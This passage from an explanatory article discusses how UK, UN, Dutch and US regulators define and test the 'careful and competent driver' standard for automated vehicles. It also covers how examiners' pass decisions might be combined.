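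As of October 2026, the principles had no legal effect. According to techUK, the Department for Transport still had to analyse the responses and Parliament had to approve the final statement. techUK expected the remaining consultation on the wider framework around the turn of the year.

### The United Nations regulation and the Dutch examiner

The UN regulation adopted in June uses nearly the same standard. *Automated vehicles* quotes it as requiring a driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test tools (including simulators) are credible, and demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor and report on vehicles in use, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant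 data.

Countries adopted identical rules under two treaties with different effects. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which doesn't include this mutual recognition. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects the regulation to enter into force in January 2027.

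Mutual recognition makes the assessors' judgement more important, because a manufacturer could seek approval in a country with lenient assessors and also sell the vehicle in stricter countries. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, sensibly treats the rules as the start of a regulatory framework, not as final proof that the technology is safe.

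According to *Automated vehicles*, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete standard for testing automated lane-keeping systems. The test would define a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. RDW could in principle put such drivers on the same road and record what they do, whereas the British draft describes behaviours without specifying who the driver is.

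Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that NHTSA, the US regulator, plans to define "behavioral competencies" with objective tests, so that a manufacturer can know for certain whether a vehicle meets them. Such tests would leave the assessor much less to decide during an assessment. Disagreements would instead arise among the people who write the tests, who would have to choose, for example, how far from a parked van the vehicle must begin to slow.

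### Who decides what a careful driver would do?

The "careful and competent" standard settles some disputes. A developer can't defend a vehicle by showing that many people drive just as badly, and can't include drunk drivers in the comparison. The standard also gives developers in different countries a common starting point.

Asking what a careful driver would do doesn't settle what to do about the half-hidden pedestrian. Suppose the vehicle passes the van without slowing, and three examiners watch the recording. Like the three judges, they may disagree about how likely she was to step out, or about the threshold for slowing. The question doesn't remove either disagreement, because each examiner probably imagines a driver who shares their own view.

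Observing real drivers would help, but it wouldn't always settle what the vehicle should do. If 60% of excellent drivers slowed for the van and 40% didn't, both choices would be consistent with careful and competent driving, so the standard would allow either and the developer would choose.

So the standard mostly moves the disagreement to the assessors. That can still be an improvement, because a regulator can train assessors, measure how often they agree and publish its reasons, whereas outsiders may be unable to see a threshold inside a company's software. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-certification agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use, initially to assess applications for commercial pilot schemes. It would be worth having several examiners mark the same recorded drives separately and publishing how far they agree.

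The agencies will also need their own rule for combining examiners' judgements. Suppose each examiner would pass a borderline vehicle half the time, independently of the others. If three examiners must all agree, the vehicle has a 12.5% chance of passing. If the developer needs only one examiner's approval and can apply three times, the chance is 87.5%. The ten principles would be the same in both cases, so the regulator should also publish the number of examiners, the votes needed and the limit on repeat attempts.
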